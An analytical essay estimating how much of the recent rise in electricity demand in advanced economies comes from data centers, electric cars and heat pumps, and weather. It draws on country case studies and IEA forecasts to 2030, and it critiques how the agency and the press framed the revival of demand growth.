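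The available figures don't show whether Norway's total demand has risen. The highest monthly consumption through the end of 2025 was 15.6 TWh, in January 2021, according to CEIC's *Norway Electricity Consumption and Generation*, which republishes official statistics. But because Norway heats with electricity, a record month mainly reflects cold weather, and annual use could have grown without a new monthly record. Battery-electric cars account for at most 1.6 TWh of any long-term increase in demand before 2025, and all road vehicles for at most 2.8 TWh. A change in winter temperatures can easily change demand by more than that.

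The same switch to electric cars raises electricity demand by a much larger percentage in the EU than in Norway. Norwegians use about 25,000 kWh of electricity per person a year, because of electric heating and industries such as aluminum smelting. People in the EU use about 5,500 kWh but own about as many cars per person. The table assumes 2,160 kWh per car in both places.

| | Norway | European Union |
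|---|---|---|
| A third of all cars are electric (32.5%) | 2.0 TWh (1.5% of demand) | 175 TWh (7%) |
| Added each year when 96% of new cars are electric | 0.4 TWh (0.3%) | 23 TWh (0.9%) |
| All cars are electric | 6 TWh (5%) | 540 TWh (22%) |

If the EU matched Norway's sales, new electric cars would add as much demand each year as the whole EU economy added in 2025. That is still less than the 2.3% annual growth that the IEA forecasts for the EU. The middle row is also close to the maximum, because once many old cars are electric, a new electric car often replaces another and adds no demand. Buyers who rushed to register cars before rules changed in January 2026 inflated Norway's figure for 2025. December registrations were more than two and a half times those of a year earlier.

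The effect also builds up slowly in Norway, where even a record year of sales replaced only about 6% of the country's cars. Most drivers charge at night (81%, according to Venter), so the cars have strained the grid less at peak hours than many people feared.

### Canada's cold winter

Canadian electricity demand rose by just over 3% in 2025, after 0.4% in 2024 and roughly a decade of almost no growth, according to the IEA. There were almost 10% more heating degree days in 2025 than in 2024. The agency forecasts that demand will grow by 1.3% a year to 2030, which it attributes to data centers and the electrification of heating and transport.

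Like the US estimate, the estimate for Canada assumes that electricity use for heating rises in proportion to heating degree days. Canadian homes use roughly 170 TWh of electricity a year, about two-fifths of it for heating. Including some electric heating in shops and offices, heating uses perhaps 80 TWh, or about 15% of the country's roughly 550 TWh. The table also includes results for a lower and a higher share, and uses 3.1% for growth in 2025.

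| Share of electricity used for heating | Growth due to colder weather (percentage points) | Remaining growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.1% |

Weather therefore accounted for about half of the growth. The United States had a similar rise in heating degree days, but the cold added only about 0.5% to its demand because a much smaller share of US electricity goes to heating. The method may understate the effect in Canada. Heat pumps become less efficient as the temperature falls, and some switch to electric heating elements on the coldest days, so their electricity use can rise faster than heating degree days. A milder or hotter summer would also change the result, and the IEA's estimate uses data only through October, which leaves out two months of the heating season.

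Weather-adjusted growth over two years supports the forecast of 1.3% less well than the single-year figure of 1.6% does. Demand grew by about 3.5% over 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 1.5 points for weather leaves 2.0%, or 1.0% a year, if the winters of 2023 and 2024 were equally cold. If 2024 was milder, its underlying growth was higher than 0.4%, and the two-year average is higher too.

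The underlying growth needed to meet the forecast also depends on how unusual the weather was in 2025. Growth of 1.3% a year adds up to 6.7% by 2030. If 2024 was mild and 2025 was normal, underlying demand has to grow by that amount. If 2024 was normal and 2025 was cold, a return to normal weather will reduce demand by about 1.5%, so underlying growth will have to average 1.6% a year to reach the same total.

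Under the forecast, Canadian demand grows by about 7 TWh a year. If a tenth of the roughly 1.9 million new cars that Canadians buy annually were electric, they would add about 0.7 TWh, using the US figure of 3,600 kWh per car a year. Heat pumps would add some demand where they replace gas or oil furnaces but reduce it where they replace electric baseboard heaters, which are very common in Quebec. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from data centers and other sources. Data centers alone could account for all 7 TWh if their average load rose by 800 megawatts a year, ten times what Irish data centers added in 2025.

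### What rooftop solar hides in Australia

Electricity demand in Australia rose by just over 1% in 2025, and the IEA forecasts growth of 1.2% a year to 2030. Whether demand is rising depends on where it is measured, because households with solar panels use part of their own output and send the rest to their neighbors.

A hypothetical house uses 6,000 kWh a year. Its panels produce 9,000 kWh, of which the household uses 2,500 kWh directly. The last column adds a battery that stores 2,200 kWh of surplus solar power a year and returns 2,000 kWh in the evenings.

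| kWh a year | No panels | Panels | Panels and battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the house | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Lost in the battery | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Bought from the grid | 6,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Sent to the grid | 0 | 6,500 | 4,300 |
| Needed from other power plants (bought minus sent) | 6,000 | −3,000 | −2,800 |

The household's use stays the same, but the electricity it buys falls by 42% with panels and by 75% with panels and a battery. The last row matters to the grid operator. It is negative because the panels produce more over the year than the house uses, and the surplus goes to other customers, replacing power from other plants. Australians call the first row underlying demand, and the last row, added up for all customers, is close to what they call operational demand.

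Nationally, electricity use can rise while demand on power plants other than rooftop solar falls. Australia uses roughly 250 TWh a year, so growth of just over 1% is about 3 TWh. Australians install roughly 3 GW of rooftop panels a year, which produce about 4 TWh. Demand on other power plants therefore falls by about 1 TWh in a year when people use 3 TWh more. In South Australia, rooftop output has at times exceeded the state's total electricity use, according to the IEA, so demand on the grid fell below zero even though homes and factories were using power as usual.

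As in the EU, the agency's growth figures seem to describe total consumption, since it puts solar at 19% of Australia's electricity supply in 2025, too large a share for solar farms alone. Total consumption is the right measure of whether people are using more electricity, but it is less certain because much of the solar power that households use themselves is never metered by a utility. Statisticians have to estimate it from the number of panels and the amount of sunshine. Rooftop panels produce roughly 30 TWh a year, so if the error in that estimate shifted by 5% of output from one year to the next, apparent demand growth would change by 1.5 TWh, half the increase in 2025. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the growth figure.

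Two new government programs will widen the gap between consumption and purchases. A subsidy that began in mid-2025 put batteries with 3.5 GWh of storage in more than 155,000 homes and small businesses in its first six months. If each battery charges and discharges once a day and loses a tenth of the energy, they waste about 0.13 TWh a year, too little to affect national demand. The other program requires retailers to offer households free electricity for at least three hours around midday. Running a washing machine at noon instead of in the evening doesn't change annual use, but people may also run air conditioners more when power is free, which would increase it.

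The forecast growth of 1.2% a year comes to about 3 TWh annually, small enough that a few large projects could change it. Four or five data centers drawing an average of 80 megawatts each would use that much, as would about 1.4 million electric cars, which is more than all the new vehicles Australians buy in a year. If households added half as many solar panels each year as they do now, and total consumption kept growing at the same pace, demand on other power plants would start rising again, by about 1 TWh a year, instead of falling by 1 TWh.

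## Data centers and electrification across the whole group

Adding the countries together gives a rough breakdown of growth for the advanced economies as a group. These sums combine the IEA's published totals with the country estimates above, so they contain the errors in both. The IEA did not calculate them itself.

### Growth in 2025

Electricity demand in advanced economies rose by about 160 TWh in 2025, a fifth of the world increase of 808 TWh. The United States added 89 TWh, the European Union 23, Canada about 17, Japan about 13, the United Kingdom 4 and Australia about 3, while Korean demand was flat. These add up to 149 TWh, which leaves about 11 TWh for Türkiye, Mexico, Norway and the other members.

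Data centers worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Even if all of this 70 TWh increase had occurred in advanced economies, it would have made up only 44% of the growth in their electricity demand. The actual share was lower because China has a quarter of the world's data-center demand.

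US data centers added 41 to 45 TWh, depending on the IEA figure used, or just over a quarter of the group's growth. That leaves 25 to 29 TWh for all other countries combined. China's data centers used about 104 TWh in 2024. The IEA reports that electricity use by China's digital services, which include data centers and mobile networks, grew by 17% in 2025. If China's data centers grew at the same rate, they added about 18 TWh, and data centers outside the US and China added only 7 to 11 TWh.

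The IEA's projections for Europe and Japan suggest a similar amount. The agency expected data centers' electricity use to rise by 70% in Europe and 80% in Japan between 2024 and 2030, or 9% to 10% a year. At those rates, Europe would have added about 6 TWh in 2025 and Japan about 2 TWh. Adding these 8 TWh to the US figure gives about 50 TWh for the group, or 31% of its demand growth.

Electrification added less, an estimated 18 to 27 TWh in total. The United States added about 7 TWh, mostly from electric cars. The European Union added roughly 7 to 13 TWh, an estimate based on 1.8 million new electric cars, some vans, trucks and plug-in hybrids, and a year's worth of heat pumps. The United Kingdom added 2.2 TWh, and Canada, Norway and the remaining members together added perhaps 2 to 5 TWh.

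The estimate above may be slightly too low. Transport contributed over 10% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA, or more than 80 TWh. The vehicles in the estimate account for only about a fifth of that. A fifth is possible, because China buys more electric cars than all other countries combined, but the table allows for up to 30 TWh of electrification.

Weather was probably a larger cause of growth than electrification. The colder winter added about 20 TWh in the United States and 8 TWh in Canada, and weather as a whole added about 8 TWh in the European Union. In Japan, weather could explain none, some or all of the 13 TWh increase. The total is 36 to 49 TWh, although a milder summer in the United States may have offset some of the extra heating there.

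| Source of growth in 2025 | Central estimate (TWh) | Range (TWh) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 50 | 46–56 | 31% |
| Electrification | 25 | 18–30 | 16% |
| Weather | 40 | 35–50 | 25% |
| All other uses (remainder) | 45 | 24–61 | 28% |
| Total | 160 | | 100% |

Data centers therefore accounted for about a third of the increase in demand, and other growth, including the effect of weather, for about half. If the weather had been like that of 2024, the group's demand would have grown by about 120 TWh, or 1.2% instead of 1.6%, and data centers would have accounted for about 42% of the increase.

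The weather also raised the group's share of world growth. Mild weather in India and Southeast Asia reduced air conditioning, while cold weather in richer countries increased heating. The IEA estimates that the net effect on world demand was less than 10 TWh. Without these weather effects, advanced economies would have accounted for about 15% of world growth, rather than the "almost 20%" the agency reports. Even 15% is three times their share over the previous decade.

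Data centers accounted for a smaller share of growth in 2024. US data centers added 29 TWh that year by the IEA's figures, and those in other advanced economies added perhaps 7 TWh, together 18% of the group's growth of 195 TWh. Their share over 2024 and 2025 combined was about 24%, so the 2025 figure alone overstates their part in the revival so far, as it does for the United States.

### Data centers to 2030

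The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will rise by 5,395 TWh between 2025 and 2030, and that advanced economies will account for close to a fifth of this, or about 1,080 TWh. US data centers are expected to account for half of US growth, or 213 TWh, which is about a fifth of the growth across all advanced economies.

The best source for the other countries is the regional projection in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report. The IEA expected world data-center demand to rise from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030.

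| Region | Increase at data centers, 2024–2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| United States | about 240 |
| China | about 175 |
| Europe | over 45 |
| Japan | about 15 |
| All other countries (remainder) | about 55 |
| World | 530 |

The United States, Europe and Japan account for 300 TWh. The remaining 55 TWh covers both advanced economies, such as Korea, Canada and Australia, and emerging ones, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, so the total for advanced economies is between 300 and 355 TWh.

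These projections are more than a year old, but the newer ones barely differ. The IEA now expects data centers worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030 instead of 945. It expects US data centers to use 426 TWh, and the 2025 projection was 425 TWh, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. So the older figures for Europe and Japan are probably still close to the agency's current expectations.

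To match the five-year forecast of total demand, the growth that already happened in 2025 has to come out:

- The United States adds 202 TWh.
- Europe and Japan add 52 TWh, which is their 60 TWh minus the estimated 8 TWh from 2025.
- Other advanced economies add perhaps 15 TWh, if they account for a little over a quarter of the remainder.

The total is about 270 TWh, or 25% of the group's growth. The share could range from just under 24%, if none of the remainder is in advanced economies, to just over 28%, if all of it is. The missing data on smaller countries matter more than how the IEA rounds the US share, since using 213 TWh for the United States instead of 202 TWh adds only one percentage point.

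In April 2025, the IEA similarly projected that data centers would account for "more than 20%" of demand growth in advanced economies to 2030. That projection started from 2024, so the comparable total is the 160 TWh of growth in 2025 plus 1,080 TWh, or 1,240 TWh. Data-center growth of 300 to 355 TWh is 24% to 29% of that total, which is consistent with the earlier projection.

It also projected that data centers would account for around 5% of demand growth in emerging economies. In the February figures, demand in those economies grows by about 4,960 TWh between 2024 and 2030, and 5% of that is about 250 TWh. In the regional table, their data centers add at most 230 TWh, and that total includes the entire 55 TWh remainder. The two estimates are closer if little of the remainder belongs to advanced economies, which suggests that data centers' share of demand growth in advanced economies is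 nearer 24% than 29%.

Data centers' share of electricity demand growth in advanced economies falls from 31% in 2025 to 25% in the IEA's forecast to 2030. They add about 54 TWh a year to 2030, up from 50 TWh in 2025, but total growth rises much more, from 160 to 216 TWh a year. Almost all of the forecast acceleration therefore comes from other sources of demand.

### Electrification and other growth to 2030

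The estimates for electrification are less certain because the IEA gives its forecasts for electric vehicles and heat pumps partly in charts without printed values. The central estimates are 35 TWh for the United States and 125 TWh for the European Union. The European figure relies on the IEA's optimistic forecast for transport.

There is far less data for the remaining members. Electrification in the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway together added a little over 3 TWh in 2025. At that rate, it would add about 16 TWh over five years. Sales are likely to rise, and Japan, Korea, Australia, Türkiye and Mexico will add some demand, so 45 TWh is a reasonable central estimate, within a range of 30 to 75 TWh.

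| Increase, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Data centers | Electrification | Other growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 202 | 35 | 189 | 426 |
| European Union | 30 | 125 | 140 | 295 |
| Other advanced economies | 38 | 45 | 275 | 358 |
| All advanced economies | 270 | 205 | 604 | 1,079 |
| Share of the group's growth | 25% | 19% | 56% | 100% |

The 30 TWh for data centers in the European Union assumes that it accounts for about three-quarters of the European increase.

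Electrification could add 110 to 270 TWh, or 10% to 25% of the group's growth. It would add 110 TWh if US sales of electric cars and heat pumps fall by half, European transport adds only 50 TWh, and many European heat pumps replace electric heaters. It would match data centers only at the high end of the range, which would require that the IEA's transport forecast is right, every European heat pump replaces a boiler, and US sales recover despite the loss of the tax credits.

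Within the group, data centers account for 47% of electricity demand growth in the United States but only about 10% in the other advanced economies, where electrification accounts for 26%. US data centers used about 540 kWh per person in 2024, already far more than those elsewhere. The IEA expects this to exceed 1,200 kWh by 2030, roughly ten times as much as in any other region.

Other growth, which covers air conditioning, new factories and all the remaining uses, is the largest category for the group as a whole and the hardest to explain. By subtraction, it comes to about 121 TWh a year. In 2025 it was 85 TWh, but the weather accounted for about 40 TWh of that. To add 121 TWh in a year of normal weather, these uses would have to grow more than twice as fast as they did in 2025 excluding the weather's effect.

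Some of this is ordinary growth in middle-income members. The IEA's forecasts for Japan, Korea, Canada and Australia add up to about 140 TWh of the 358 TWh in the third row. That leaves almost 220 TWh, or 43 TWh a year, for the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Mexico and the other smaller members, which together added only about 15 TWh in 2025.

Such growth is possible according to the IEA's regional tables, but only under favorable assumptions. European countries outside the EU add 124 TWh by 2030, some of it in Ukraine and other countries outside the group. At least 90 TWh would then have to come from Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel and New Zealand. For comparison, all of Latin America, including Brazil, adds about 207 TWh. The group's forecast share of world growth could also be slightly less than a fifth. Each percentage point is 54 TWh, so a share of 18% would halve the gap.

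Advanced economies will probably account for a little less than a fifth of world demand growth in 2026. The IEA expects world demand to grow by 3.6% this year and 3.8% in 2027, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA* (2026). Growth of 3.6% on the revised total for 2025 is about 1,030 TWh, a fifth of which is 206 TWh. The US and EU forecasts for 2026 account for about 135 to 143 TWh of that, so the other advanced economies would have to add 63 to 71 TWh to reach a fifth. They added 48 TWh in 2025, when a cold winter raised demand in Canada, and OCCTO forecasts almost no growth in Japan.

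AI may also affect the "other growth" category indirectly. If it makes economies grow faster, people and companies will use more energy. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, mainly in advanced economies and especially the United States. But AI could also save around 300 TWh of electricity a year worldwide if building owners widely used it to improve control of heating and cooling. Because the two effects are uncertain and similar in size, neither is a good reason to change the estimates for 2030.

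### How much depends on US data centers

US data centers account for three-quarters of the group's data-center growth, so the group estimate depends mainly on the US. The table shows the effect of raising and lowering US data-center growth by a third, or 67 TWh, with all other uses unchanged. It also includes Berkeley Lab's projection of 415 TWh and a case in which other growth continues at its weather-adjusted 2025 rate of about 45 TWh a year.

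| Case | Total growth, 2025–2030 (TWh) | Growth per year | Data centers | Electrification | Other growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1,079 | 2.0% | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| US data-center growth a third lower | 1,012 | 1.9% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| US data-center growth a third higher | 1,146 | 2.2% | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| Berkeley Lab's projection for US data centers | 1,292 | 2.4% | 37% | 16% | 47% |
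| Slow other growth | 700 | 1.3% | 39% | 29% | 32% |

If the estimate for US data centers is off by a third, their share of the group's demand growth changes by four or five percentage points, and the group's growth rate changes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The effect is larger within the United States, where their share of growth would be between 38% and 55%.

The last row, which matters more, assumes that electricity use in homes, shops and factories keeps growing only as fast as it did in 2025. Total growth then falls by a third and the data-center share rises to 39%, although data centers use no more electricity than in the central estimate. As in the European and Japanese figures, weak growth elsewhere can make a modest increase in data-center demand look dominant.

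The IEA's forecast for US data centers also looks low, while its forecasts for other uses look high in both the United States and Europe. Both errors would make data centers' share of growth look too small. A share of 25% is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, and 25% to 40% is more likely. Even at 40%, most of the growth would come from other sources.

### The World Energy Outlook of November 2026

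The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is about 50 TWh more than the agency projected in April, although part of the difference may be rounding.

The higher total changes the group's data-center share only slightly. Advanced economies account for about 58% of data-center growth in the central estimate, so their part of the extra 50 TWh would be 29 TWh, which would raise the share from 25% to 27%. If all 50 TWh were in advanced economies, the share would be 28%.

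A change of this size is small compared with the uncertainty after 2030. In 2025 the IEA's central projection for 2035 was around 1,200 TWh, with a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh. At the low end, demand levels off as efficiency gains offset the growth in equipment, much as they did in the 2010s. In April 2026 the agency judged that shortages had made the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand after 2030 could exceed its earlier range.

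### How the IEA and the press described the revival

The IEA gives data centers more prominence than their share of growth justifies, though most of its statements are accurate. In an April 2025 press release, it projected that data centers would drive more than 20% of growth in advanced economies, "putting the power sector in those economies back on a growth footing". Data centers can't do that alone with a fifth or a quarter of the growth. Without any increase at data centers, the group's demand would still have risen by about 110 TWh in 2025, or about 70 TWh after adjusting for weather. That is twice the average annual growth of the previous decade.

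The release makes a stronger case that data centers drive demand growth in the United States. Rising consumption by data centers there offset declines in other uses between 2018 and 2023, keeping total demand flat, and data centers now account for about half of demand growth.

That November, Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, said more cautiously that data centers and AI were "helping drive up electricity use in advanced economies", as Creamer (2025) reports in *Age of Electricity is here, IEA declares*. But he also pointed out that investment in data centers would reach $580 billion in 2025, more than the $540 billion spent on oil supply. Investment is a poor guide to electricity use, because most of the money pays for chips and other equipment. Data centers' electricity use rose by 70 TWh that year, less than a tenth of the growth in world demand.

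In the April release, Birol said data centers would account for "more than half" of demand growth in Japan, which doesn't fit the IEA's later forecast. The agency projected about 15 TWh of growth at Japanese data centers to 2030, so total growth would have to be under 30 TWh for him to be right. In February 2026 the agency forecast about twice that total, which would lower the share to roughly a quarter. Birol's statement may still turn out to be right, since OCCTO expects much faster growth at data centers and slower growth overall, and on its figures data centers account for nearly all of the increase.

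The IEA reported in April 2026 that electricity demand grew by 17% at data centers and by 3% worldwide. Data centers use so little of the world's electricity that demand from everything else still grew by 2.7%.

The headline of Razzouk's article on world electricity demand in 2025 names electric vehicles and data centers, but the article lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main sources of growth. Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that electric vehicles and data centers, the fastest-growing uses, also added the most demand.

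The IEA expects data centers to account for more than 20% of the growth in total electricity demand in advanced economies and around 5% in emerging economies. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* misreports these figures as each group's share of the growth in data centers' consumption. Those shares should add up to 100%, because the two groups together include every country. Advanced economies actually account for roughly 60% of that growth and emerging economies for 40%.

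The *World Energy Outlook 2026* has a different emphasis from the 2025 edition. The agency announced it under the headline *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), which is about the energy crisis and leaves out data centers and the return of demand growth.
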